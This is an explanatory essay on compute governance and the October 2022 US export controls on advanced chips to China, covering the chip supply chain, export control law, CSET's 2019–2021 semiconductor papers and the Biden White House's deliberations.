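# Compute governance research and the October 2022 US chip export controls on China

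## Computing power, chips and export controls

Compute governance means controlling or tracking computing power to influence who develops artificial intelligence and how. Computing power, or "compute", is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips. A prominent example is the set of export controls that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued on October 7, 2022, which restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Researchers with ties to the AI safety community had been studying such restrictions since 2019, and several of them worked in the White House while officials prepared the rule. It is unclear how much the research shaped the policy. The effect of the controls is also uncertain. Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI welcomed them as a way to buy time,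 while others feared that they would start an arms race.

### Why compute

Developing an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to combine them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that policymakers should focus on compute, partly because AI progress depends heavily on it. The amount of compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months after 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Cheaper chips cannot account for that growth, because the computation a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more. Developers bought more chips because the results justified the expense. A model's error on its training task tends to fall along a power-law curve as compute grows, so each tenfold increase cuts the error by a roughly constant fraction. The curve predicts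 particular skills less well, because they can appear suddenly.

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a good target for governance because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a concentrated supply chain produces it. The other inputs to AI mostly lack these four properties. Talent, for example, is also important, but a government can hardly measure or confine it.

A large AI data centre is hard to hide. Amazon's cloud division announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which Sastry and colleagues estimate would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Most buildings of that scale are visible in satellite images, but the images cannot show which models run inside, and a determined state might build underground.

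Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone who has a copy of a published idea can copy it again with almost no effort. For this reason, the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

Compute can also be measured in a way that the skill of a research team cannot. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and owners to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that limit, running at full capacity, would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations.

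ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that production of the most advanced chips relies on, so a country that cannot buy from ASML has no other supplier. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Sastry and colleagues explain the appeal of governing compute, but they published sixteen months after the October 2022 controls, so their paper cannot have prompted the rule. They cite the controls as one of several ways in which governments already govern compute, and are careful not to endorse them. Much of their discussion covers measures that have little to do with trade bans, such as an international registry of chips or a requirement that cloud companies report very large jobs. They also concede that governing compute can fail, because better algorithms get more out of each chip, some dangerous specialised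 models may need little compute, and buyers whom a government shuts out have a reason to smuggle chips or build their own industry.

### From design software to finished chip

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that they can deny it to everyone else. The supply chain for AI chips has several. It begins with electronic design automation, the software engineers use to lay out and check circuits too intricate to draw by hand. American firms dominate this market. The next step is chip design, led by the American company Nvidia, whose graphics processing units turned out to suit the arithmetic of AI training. Nvidia pays other companies to make its chips.

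Chip factories need chipmaking tools, which the regulations call semiconductor manufacturing equipment. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and other machines deposit layers of material or etch them away. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, according to *Running Target*, Rhodium Group's autumn 2022 analysis of US technology policy. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can also make quite advanced chips, but less efficiently. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are major American toolmakers. In *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* (2022), the Washington think tank CSIS judged that Chinese manufacturers could not make advanced chips at home without American design software and tools.

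The American share is much smaller in fabrication, the making of the chip itself. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips. The industry ranks manufacturing processes by "node", a label in nanometres that once described the size of features on the chip. The label no longer corresponds to a physical size, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process.

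A finished processor still needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside it and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy, and advanced packaging, which joins the two into one unit. The figures for these last steps are the least reliable. Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned analysis, attributes most of the memory to South Korean firms and most of the packaging to Taiwanese firms. The country shares for earlier steps come from the trade publication Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025).

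| Step | Who holds it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Design software and licensed design blocks | United States 68%, EU 25% | Evertiq |
| Chip design | United States 51%, EU 10%; Nvidia alone has over 90% of data-centre graphics processors | Evertiq; Sastry and colleagues |
| Chipmaking tools | United States 47%, Japan 26%, EU 18%; ASML is the only maker of EUV machines | Evertiq; Sastry and colleagues |
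| Fabrication | Taiwan's TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing at 10 nanometres and below in 2020; the United States has 10% of fabrication of all kinds | Sastry and colleagues; Evertiq |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, about 88% | Closelooknet |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan, about 75% | Closelooknet |

Evertiq's shares describe the chip industry as a whole, so they understate how few firms matter at the leading edge. They do show that the United States makes few of the world's chips, even though factories in Taiwan and South Korea depend on its software and machines. An export ban that covered only goods shipped from the United States would therefore miss most of the chip trade.

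### How a US export control works

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Commerce Control List of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Whether an exporter needs a licence for a listed item depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it. The bureau can approve an application, refuse it or attach conditions. It usually announces beforehand whether it will review applications case by case or under a "presumption of denial", which means an applicant should expect a refusal, though approval remains possible. The Act also lets the bureau issue export control rules without first publishing a draft for comment, so a control can take effect almost at once.

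While the Control List covers goods, the Entity List names foreign firms, institutions and individuals who the government has reasonable cause to believe are acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. Sellers may need a licence to supply them even with ordinary goods that would otherwise need none. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the list. It can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

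In May 2019 the US government added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) mainly cites Huawei's alleged dealings with Iran. Federal prosecutors had charged Huawei on 13 counts, including causing goods, technology and banking services to reach Iran without the licences that US sanctions require. The bureau required a licence to supply the listed companies with any item subject to its regulations, and it reviewed applications with a presumption of denial.

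That left a large gap, because Huawei had its own chip designers and could hire foreign factories to make their designs. The legal news site JD Supra reported the Commerce Department's complaint that Huawei was still ordering chips from overseas foundries that used American software and technology. In May 2020 the department closed much of the gap by extending the foreign direct product rule, a long-standing provision that applies US export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. Its announcement, reproduced in AJOT's *Restricts Products Designed and Produced with U.S. Technologies*, described Huawei's foreign orders as an effort to undermine the controls. The department amended the rule again that August and listed 38 more Huawei affiliates, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Publishes Final "Direct Product" Rule for Huawei* (2020).

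The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* sets out the two parts of the resulting test. First, the item must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. Second, the seller must know that a designated company such as Huawei is a party to the deal, or that the item will go into something that company makes or buys. A foundry in Taiwan that produces a Huawei processor on American machines therefore needs an American licence to deliver it, even though neither the foundry nor the chip has ever been in the United States. The rule also covers unfinished wafers, so splitting the work between two factories does not avoid it.

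In December 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security also put on its Entity List SMIC, the Chinese contract chipmaker that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross called a "national champion", this time on military grounds. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) cites China's doctrine of military-civil fusion, under which commercial technology is to serve the armed forces, and evidence of dealings between SMIC and Chinese military industry. In the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds China's SMIC to the Entity List* (2020), Ross spoke of an "increasingly belligerent adversary". The bureau would apply a presumption of denial to items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, including EUV technology, and consider all other items case by case. It had not drawn such a technical line for Huawei in 2019. The Trump administration had also pressed the Dutch government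 to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, and according to CSIS this set the practical limit on Chinese chipmaking.

Before October 2022, Washington was already restricting China's chip supply, and most of the legal mechanisms for doing so were in place. Its stated reasons were sanctions and military power. Neither concerned the safety of AI systems, though the government may also have had motives it didn't state. Any claim that safety research brought about the October 2022 controls has to account for these earlier restrictions.

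Enforcement was also partial. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the bureau reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress. Not all of those goods necessarily shipped, but approvals on this scale were far from an embargo. Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, and Honor, which the bureau never listed, resumed working with American suppliers. Direct US exports of chipmaking tools to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021. By autumn 2022 SMIC was reportedly making chips below 10 nanometres on older DUV machines, as Rhodium Group noted, although producing a few working chips is much easier than producing a steady supply. Companies can get around a list of names by splitting,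 renaming themselves or buying through others. The October 2022 controls instead set technical thresholds for chips and tools and applied them to China as a whole.

### A lead to spend, a race to fear

In the debate over the controls, a lead is the time by which one country's or firm's best AI systems are ahead of another's. Safety strategists, who try to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI through policy or strategy, tend to treat a lead as time that can be used for safety work. A developer a year ahead could take six months to test a model and fix its faults and still release it first, which would be impossible with a lead of two weeks. Export controls might lengthen the lead by slowing whoever is behind, but no export rule requires the leader to use the extra time for safety. US officials used the word differently. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser,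 dropped the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and said that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in fields such as advanced chips, in a speech that Rhodium Group quotes. He meant a lead in technology, which may or may not become a lead in AI systems, and he wanted the United States to keep it, whereas using a lead for safety work means giving up part of it.

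Race dynamics are the pressure on competitors to move faster and take less care because each fears being overtaken. Suppose two laboratories would both prefer to test a new model for six months. If each suspects that the other will release at once, both may skip the tests. Theorists have built formal models of this trade-off, but the informal example is enough to show that fear can lead a laboratory to take less care even when its rival is far behind. An export control could ease or increase this pressure. It might leave the follower so far back that the leader relaxes, or it might persuade the follower that it is in a contest it must win. CSIS expected something like the latter. Within weeks of the announcement, it predicted that the controls would confirm Beijing's belief in an American policy of containment and make it redouble its drive for self-reliance in chips. That prediction was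 about chip production, whereas the arms-race worry also assumes that a government in a hurry would lead laboratories to take less care with their models.

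## The semiconductor papers of 2019 to 2021

Between December 2019 and January 2021, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, two researchers at a new think tank in Washington, set out a plan for holding back China's chip industry. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan would stop selling China the machines that make advanced chips, while American, Taiwanese and South Korean firms would keep selling it most of the chips. China would depend on foreign chips for as long as it could not build the machines, and the chip suppliers could refuse particular buyers, such as its army. Khan and Flynn based their argument mainly on national security and human rights, and discussed the safety of AI systems in only a few lines.

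### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Jason Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, in January 2019. He had recently run IARPA, the agency that funds high-risk research for the American intelligence services. Before that, he had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where philosophers and scientists studied threats to human survival. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to the effective altruism movement, gave $55 million over five years to launch CSET as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI.

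In Daniels and Chang's *National Power After AI* (2021), CSET told its Washington audience that it studied the security effects of emerging technology, provided nonpartisan analysis and aimed to prepare a generation of policymakers, analysts and diplomats. It did not mention catastrophic risk. Matheny, Khan and a third CSET author, Ben Buchanan, later worked in the Biden White House.

The ties to Oxford went beyond Matheny. Flynn had worked in the Future of Humanity Institute's AI governance group, which Allan Dafoe led. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) thanked Jade Leung of the same group for comments, along with Amanda Askell, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, and Helen Toner, who had come to CSET from Open Philanthropy. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, took part of his framework from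 a paper by Dafoe and Jeffrey Ding on "strategic assets". They argued that an importing country is vulnerable when it needs a steady supply of a good, a few foreign suppliers control that good, and neither supply nor demand responds much to price. Khan thought AI chips were a clear example.

People in this circle agreed more readily on the importance of chips than on what to do about them. The Oxford researchers, for example, were not enthusiastic about trade bans. In *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019) wrote that it was less than constructive for Senator Josh Hawley to introduce a bill restricting technology transfers to China.

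### Why machines and not software

Buchanan made the general case for focusing on chips. CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020) divided machine learning into data, algorithms and computing power. Computer scientists had long used this division, and Buchanan offered it to officials as a way to sort their options. In a CSET article, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, he applied it to the contest with China and argued that data and algorithms drew most of the attention although computing power mattered more. The framework gave officials a reason to look at hardware, but it did not identify which hardware to withhold or from whom.

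Flynn took up that narrower problem in February 2020. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 had required the Commerce Department to consider controls on emerging technologies, and the department had listed AI as a candidate. Flynn advised against controls on general-purpose AI software, untrained algorithms and most datasets. American companies already gave much of that software away, since they profited from outsiders' improvements and from recruits who knew how to use it, so a licence rule would hardly slow its spread. The rule would also do damage at home, because under American law a company can "export" controlled technical data by showing them to a foreign employee in California, and more than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants. Flynn thought software and trained models built for military or surveillance uses deserved controls, but judged that existing rules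 covered them.

ASML made a few dozen of its most advanced lithography machines a year, at about $116 million each, and could not keep up with orders. Chipmaking tools that large and rare are hard to steal or smuggle. Flynn also doubted that China could copy them, because they depended on decades of production experience and billions of dollars of research.

Khan had reached the same conclusion two months earlier by studying each step of the supply chain. He found that lithography was the main chokepoint and that the tools for depositing, etching and inspecting layers were secondary ones. Besides ASML's EUV machines, he singled out argon fluoride immersion machines, the most capable of the older DUV kind, which only ASML and Japan's Nikon sold. If China could buy neither, nor the best American and Japanese tools for the other steps, its factories would eventually fall back to the 90-nanometre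 process at best. Leading AI chips were already at 16 nanometres or below. China could still train AI systems on worse chips, but Khan and Alexander Mann estimated in CSET's *AI Chips* of April 2020 that older or general-purpose chips could make the same work tens to thousands of times more expensive.

The papers grew bolder within four months. In December 2019 Khan wrote only that joint controls by the three toolmaking countries "could" preserve their advantage. He also warned that toolmakers would lose sales, that some might move abroad as American satellite firms had done, and that China might retaliate, but he left a full assessment of these drawbacks for later. By February 2020 Flynn was calling controls on tools a high priority, and in April Khan and Flynn wrote in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that the three countries "can and should" impose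 them. Little new evidence about how China would respond had appeared in that time.

Khan and Flynn's joint paper added detail on the economics of chip factories. In 2019, 94 companies had or planned factories that could make chips at 180 nanometres or better, a process dating from 1999, but only three had or planned one for 5 nanometres. A leading factory cost more than $10 billion, with tools making up as much as 80% of the cost. Since the world market could support only a handful of such factories, Khan and Flynn reasoned that any China gained through subsidies would displace one in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States. SMIC received state support worth more than 40% of its revenue, compared with roughly 1% to 3% for its three big foreign rivals.

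### Where to draw the line

Khan's first brief discussed a cut-off of 45 or 65 nanometres for a ban on "advanced" tools, and the paper with Flynn settled on 45. International lists already covered lithography machines of that class, but governments usually granted the export licences, and Khan and Flynn wanted governments to refuse them.

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021), the longest and most detailed of the papers, compared four cut-offs. A strict one would leave China with only very old and costly chips but deprive toolmakers of a large market, while a lenient one would cost toolmakers little but hinder China less.

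| Ban on tools for chips at or below | Cost of using the best chips still open to China's factories, against 5-nanometre chips | Projected Chinese spending on such tools in 2021 | China's existing capacity at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nanometres | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Significant |
| 28 nanometres | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Small |
| 16 nanometres | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Minimal |
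| 5 nanometres | Less than twice | None | None |

Khan now called the 45-nanometre line the boldest choice and thought that 28 or 16 would hold up better, with 5 as a fallback. SMIC already owned plenty of equipment for making 40-nanometre chips, so a ban could stop new factories at that level but could not quickly close the old ones. At 16 nanometres, China had almost no equipment, was making no broad effort to build its own, and bought so few tools that a ban would cost foreign firms little.

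Khan also found a flaw in the 10-nanometre limit that Washington had just set for SMIC. The limit covered only items "uniquely required" for chips at that level, and he pointed out that factories typically use nearly all of the American tools in question for 14-nanometre chips too. Those tools therefore fell under case-by-case review, in which officials usually granted approval.

His list of items to control had also grown. Besides lithography and other chipmaking tools, it now included photomasks, the stencils that carry a circuit pattern, and photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that factories must keep buying. Running out of photoresist stops a factory much sooner than ageing machines do. He also wanted to cut Chinese factories off from American help with design software, a market in which US firms held a 96% share. He would deny the software to China's chip designers only if controls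 on the factories failed, because the designers could pirate it and American firms would lose the sales.

### Selling China the chips

All the CSET papers that made recommendations on the subject supported continuing most chip sales. Flynn, the most emphatic, wrote that broad controls on AI chips would be "counter productive" at that time because Chinese customers who could not buy from Nvidia or Intel would buy from Chinese firms, which would use the money and experience to improve. He favored blocking sales only to certain buyers and for certain uses.

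His example was the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. US controls stopped Intel from supplying its Xeon processors, so China used a processor of its own design. Less than a year and a half later, TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world, and it remained so for two years. Flynn suspected that the Chinese chips came from a factory with imported American tools, though he admitted it was unclear who made them. The case is weaker than he made it sound. China had been building supercomputers on earlier Sunway processors since 2011, so the ban may have sped up the national programme but did not create it. The case is still a fair illustration of a government blocking sales of a product while allowing sales of the tools to make it.

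Khan and Flynn turned the argument into a strategy for keeping China dependent on imported chips. First, the toolmaking countries deny China chipmaking machines, which keeps its own factories behind. They keep exporting chips for peaceful commercial uses, so Chinese firms have little reason to buy inferior local ones. The chip-producing countries can then withhold chips from the Chinese military and surveillance agencies, which have no other supplier. The order matters because withholding chips first would give Chinese chipmakers a captive market while they could still buy the equipment to serve it.

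Khan and Flynn estimated what the first step could achieve. Chinese firms had 15.2% of the world's chipmaking capacity, or 3% with advanced chips weighted more heavily. If they lost all their capacity at 45 nanometres and below, those shares would drop to 10.6% and 0.2%. The lower figures assume that China would fail to replace the foreign tools, and don't measure how likely that was.

There was also a financial case for allowing chip sales. Khan put private Chinese spending on American and allied chips in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while Beijing's subsidies to its own industry came to about $15 billion. A broad chip ban could therefore harm American companies in a way that a tool ban would not, and it would take away income that paid for their research. Khan devoted a section to this in 2021, headed "Permit Chip Exports for Civilian Uses". He would still refuse sales to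 the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human rights violators and firms that worked with the military.

Khan noted that the US Defense Department used less than 1% of the world's chips and that China's military was unlikely to use much more, so refusing to sell to it would barely reduce sales. But a buyer that needs so few chips can get them by diverting a tiny share of the civilian trade. China's doctrine of military-civil fusion, which the Commerce Department had cited against SMIC, made it even harder for sellers to know whether a civilian buyer was supplying the military. Khan proposed that exporters report who bought AI chips and how many, and that cloud companies check the identity of anyone buying computing time on a large scale, since a Chinese firm could otherwise use an American shell company to rent chips that it could not import.

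Flynn's own reasoning raises a further difficulty, because if a ban on chips pushes China to make its own, a ban on chipmaking tools should have the same effect. Khan and Flynn thought making the tools would be too hard. China made about 2% of the world's chipmaking tools, and its main state chip fund had put 65% of its first $12.7 billion into factories and only 8% into tools and materials. But a country that can buy good machines abroad has little reason to subsidise bad ones at home, so low spending before a ban is poor evidence of what China would spend after it. In 2021 Khan took this seriously and considered a ban on lithography tools alone risky, because China could put billions a year into that one technology and import everything else. He preferred to withhold many kinds of tool together, so that China would have to replace them all. He expected China to need at least a decade to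 produce EUV machines commercially, but accepted that it might do so sooner.

### What the plan asked of allies

The United States could not impose the tool ban alone, since it made no advanced lithography machines. It needed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China immersion machines as well as EUV ones, and Japan to do the same with Nikon. The Dutch had already let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse in 2019. In both 2019 and 2021, Khan proposed that if the Dutch went no further, the United States and Japan should withhold the other tools that their firms dominated. He admitted in 2021 that this fallback would be more complicated and might not work for as long, because those tools are less specific to one generation of chip and China was closer to making some of them.

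By then Khan had also mapped the smaller partners. Germany supplied mirrors and laser parts for ASML's machines, Britain made some etching tools, and South Korea and Taiwan would have to help with masks and, later, with controls on chips. The existing forum for export controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had 42 members, including Russia. Khan wanted the chip-producing countries to form their own smaller group.

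To persuade allies, he proposed that the United States restrict its own toolmakers at the same time, so that it shared the loss, and pay for research at the affected companies in amounts equal to their lost gross margin. He expected the loss to be short because the world would still need the same number of chips, and factories elsewhere would buy the tools that China could not. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, had said much the same when the company lost the Chinese EUV order.

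Khan distrusted unilateral controls. After Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, leading American chip firms had median revenue declines of 4% to 9%, and Huawei turned to suppliers elsewhere. He knew that TSMC had obeyed the foreign direct product rule when Washington extended it against Huawei, but he thought Washington should reserve the rule for major security risks on which its allies would not cooperate, or use it as a bargaining tool.

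Khan gave less attention to how China might respond. Beijing might restrict exports of rare earths or gallium, punish foreign companies or spend more on its own technology. He thought drastic action unlikely because it would drive business out of China. He also wrote that if Beijing ended its chip subsidies, Washington could drop the stricter versions of the controls, for example by restricting only the most advanced lithography.

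### The commission's version

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence backed the plan in its *Final Report*, published in March 2021. Congress had created the commission in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Matheny was one of its fifteen members.

The commission urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. It asked Washington to agree with the Netherlands and Japan on a presumption of denial for tools that could make chips at 16 nanometres or below, naming EUV and argon fluoride immersion lithography. Khan had preferred that cut-off, along with one other, two months earlier. The commission also stopped short of a general ban on AI chips, and proposed controls on their use in human rights abuses. It recommended public money for American chip factories and research as well. It justified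 these measures on competitive grounds, arguing that the country had to keep its technological advantage over China and could not safely rely on factories in Taiwan.

CSET plausibly influenced the commission through Matheny's seat, but other people in Washington were thinking along similar lines. In the same month as Khan and Flynn's joint paper, the Center for a New American Security, an established defence think tank, published *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020), which called on the leading democracies to rethink their high-end technology exports and used semiconductors as its case study. The Trump administration had been pressing the Dutch over EUV before any of the CSET papers appeared. Khan and Flynn added detail about which tools to restrict, at what cut-off, with which partners and at what cost.

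The commission also heard from groups openly worried about catastrophe. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley answered its call for comments in September 2020 with *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). Safety groups could address a national security body under their own names, so CSET's different vocabulary was at least partly a choice.

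### Advantage, democracy and safety

Khan's 2019 brief, as its title indicated, was about competitive advantage. Flynn warned of "substantial national and global security risks" if the democracies lost their lead in AI, and he ended with global stability and human rights. Their joint paper focused on democracy. Khan and Flynn wanted democratic states to control the best chips because those chips ran weapons, surveillance systems and supercomputers for nuclear design. In 2021 Khan added a concern for the security of America's chip supply, and wrote that he did not want export controls to serve purely economic ends.

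The kind of safety that Open Philanthropy worried about appears most clearly in a one-page box in Khan's 2021 paper, "An AI Governance Proposal". In it, he suggested that the United States and its allies monitor sales of the chips needed to train the most advanced AI systems. They could then cut off anyone who developed AI unsafely or unethically, in ways that might start "a race to the bottom compromising safety in advanced systems", or who put it to military use. The proposal is very close to what later writers called compute governance. Khan also expected chip controls to prevent arms races by keeping dangerous technologies from spreading, whereas later critics feared that the controls would start one.

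The proposal had a large gap, though, because its reporting rules would cover only chips going to or moving within "countries of concern". An American laboratory that cut corners to beat another American laboratory would have had nothing to report. Khan seems to have assumed that democracies would ensure AI developed safely if they controlled advanced chips, but the papers contain no mechanism to make them do so.

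Writers who began from the risks of AI had less to say about China. Tim Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) came out before CSET existed. Hwang complained that studies of AI's effects on society had mostly ignored hardware, and he examined how chip designs, training methods and supply chains might shape where people could use AI and what harm it might do. He was concerned with more than catastrophe, and he focused more on explaining how hardware shapes AI's effects than on proposing policy. Lennart Heim's concerns were closer to those behind Open Philanthropy's grant. In *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, he asked how growth in computing power could help to forecast AI systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and how controlling computing power could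 help to govern them. He wrote it during a fellowship with a Stanford group that studies existential risks. Much of the series was a survey and a list of research questions, and it appeared after the commission had reported.

People with safety connections wrote the detailed plans for export controls before the explicit safety theory of compute was well developed, and they argued for the controls on national security grounds. Some of the CSET authors may have cared more about catastrophic risk than they put in print, since they were writing for officials, and in 2020 few officials would have acted on a warning about future AI systems. But the argument they gave those officials was about China, and an official could accept all of it without thinking AI dangerous in itself.

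## The White House decision of 2021 and 2022

President Biden's staff took about twenty months to prepare the October 2022 controls. A small group at the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, pushed for them over objections from the Treasury and the Commerce Department. Most of the group had come from CSET. There is good evidence that the group shaped the decision, but little evidence that concern about AI safety was their reason. The Pentagon's fears about China's army, along with the precedents from Trump's first term, might have led to similar controls without the group.

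The most detailed account is *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, by Chivvis and Hsia of the Carnegie Endowment (2026), who interviewed 33 former Biden officials. Their pages on export controls rely mainly on four unnamed people, three from the White House and one from the Treasury. A second account, The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), draws on more than two dozen current and former officials. The two accounts are not fully independent, because Chivvis and Hsia cite the article and some of the same people may have spoken to both.

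### The officials

Five people matter most to the question of influence.

| Official | Before | Post in the White House |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director of CSET, member of the AI commission | Deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, shared between the NSC and the Office of Science and Technology Policy |
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET | NSC senior director for technology and national security |
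| Saif Khan | CSET | NSC director for technology and national security |
| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown professor and senior fellow at CSET | NSC director for technology and national security, later special adviser on AI |
| Chris McGuire | State Department official on loan to the AI commission as its director of research | NSC technology team, deputy senior director from 2022 |

Matheny had the broadest role, covering technology policy at home and abroad, until he left in 2022 to run the RAND Corporation. But several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the controls because he got Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to work together on them. A former Commerce official said Chhabra knew exactly what he was doing from his first day.

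Matheny, Chhabra, Khan and Buchanan count as "safety-adjacent", a label for people linked to the AI safety community by funding, employer or stated aims, through CSET, which Open Philanthropy had funded. The label is not a claim about what any of them believed. McGuire, by contrast, spent more than a decade as a career official, according to CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*, and came to the subject through the AI commission, whose report had endorsed controls on chipmaking tools.

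### A plan by the end of 2021

The Wire China reported that the group had instructions to start work on chipmaking tools as early as Biden's presidential transition. With backing from national security adviser Jake Sullivan, the group then extended the plan to AI chips. It also proposed using the foreign direct product rule so that companies outside the United States could not supply China either.

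By turning to chip controls, the group departed from CSET's advice to keep selling most chips to China. Khan had repeated that advice in January 2021, months before he joined the NSC. No public document explains the change.

Early intelligence briefings persuaded officials in the new administration that the United States risked falling behind technologically by 2030, and that China might be able to defeat it militarily before the end of the decade. McGuire and Chhabra, working with the NSC's international economics staff, looked for chokepoints in the chip supply chain and for legal powers to use them. According to Chivvis and Hsia, the NSC's technology staff also worked with the Pentagon and had informal channels to unnamed leading AI laboratories. By summer 2021 the staff had settled their approach in an internal strategy paper, and the Principals Committee, the NSC's cabinet-level group,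 approved it. Officials kept the paper and most of the work that followed secret because they did not want Beijing to learn how much they were planning, and the paper remains secret.

A first version of the controls was ready in late 2021. An anecdote from The Wire China supports that date. Two people recalled Sullivan asking at a Christmas party, as Russian troops gathered on Ukraine's border, why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. Washington applied the foreign direct product rule to Russia immediately after the invasion in February 2022, but did not carry out the plan for China until eight months later.

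### Why early restrictions seemed to matter

Buchanan and his colleagues arrived in government convinced that AI systems would keep improving as developers used more computing power. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, he dated his conviction to between 2018 and 2020. A 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, some of whom later founded the AI company Anthropic, had measured the relationship, which researchers call a scaling law. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 provided further evidence that May. Buchanan said he believed the hypothesis in 2021 but could not have proved it to anyone.

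Few people in Washington would have taken scaling for granted when the controls came out, a month before ChatGPT. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, interviewing McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, remarked that people inside the laboratories believed in scaling at that point, while many outside did not.

The NSC staff concluded from this that small measures at "the start of the scaling curve" would have large effects in the long run, a former White House official told Chivvis and Hsia. Invented growth rates illustrate how that could work. Suppose that American and Chinese developers start with equal computing power and that both totals would grow fourfold every year, but controls hold Chinese growth to twofold. The Americans have twice as much computing power as the Chinese after one year and 32 times as much after five.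 China has then reached the level that the Americans passed two and a half years earlier. If the controls had started two years later, the Americans would have only eight times as much after five years, and their lead would be a year and a half.

The growing gap depends on the assumption that the controls slow the growth of China's computing power year after year. If they instead halved that computing power once, and China then expanded at the American pace, the lead would stay at six months.

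A gap in computing power also leads to a smaller gap in performance. Chivvis and Hsia write that the officials assumed an "exponential correlation" between computing power and AI capabilities, which is a loose summary of the research. If every doubling of computing power cut a model's error by 5%, a developer with 32 times less computing power would have an error about 29% higher. That might be a small handicap, or it might leave the developer's system unable to find software flaws that a rival's system could find unaided. The officials bet that such differences would matter a great deal and that China would not make them up with better algorithms.

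### Treasury and Commerce

The agencies agreed that Washington needed some controls but disagreed about how far to go and whether the controls would work. The NSC, Pentagon, State Department and Energy Department favoured strict limits, while Commerce, the US Trade Representative and above all the Treasury resisted them.

Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, preferred to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. A senior Treasury official told Chivvis and Hsia that China would probably catch up whatever Washington did. If Chinese AI systems ran on American hardware, the United States would have some leverage when the two governments negotiated over AI. A ban would push Beijing to build up its own chip industry, and China might end up nearly as capable and no longer dependent. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned toward the same view. In December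 2024, after two years of enforcing the controls, she called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand".

The Treasury's argument about chips was close to the one Khan and Flynn had published, but former CSET researchers now opposed it.

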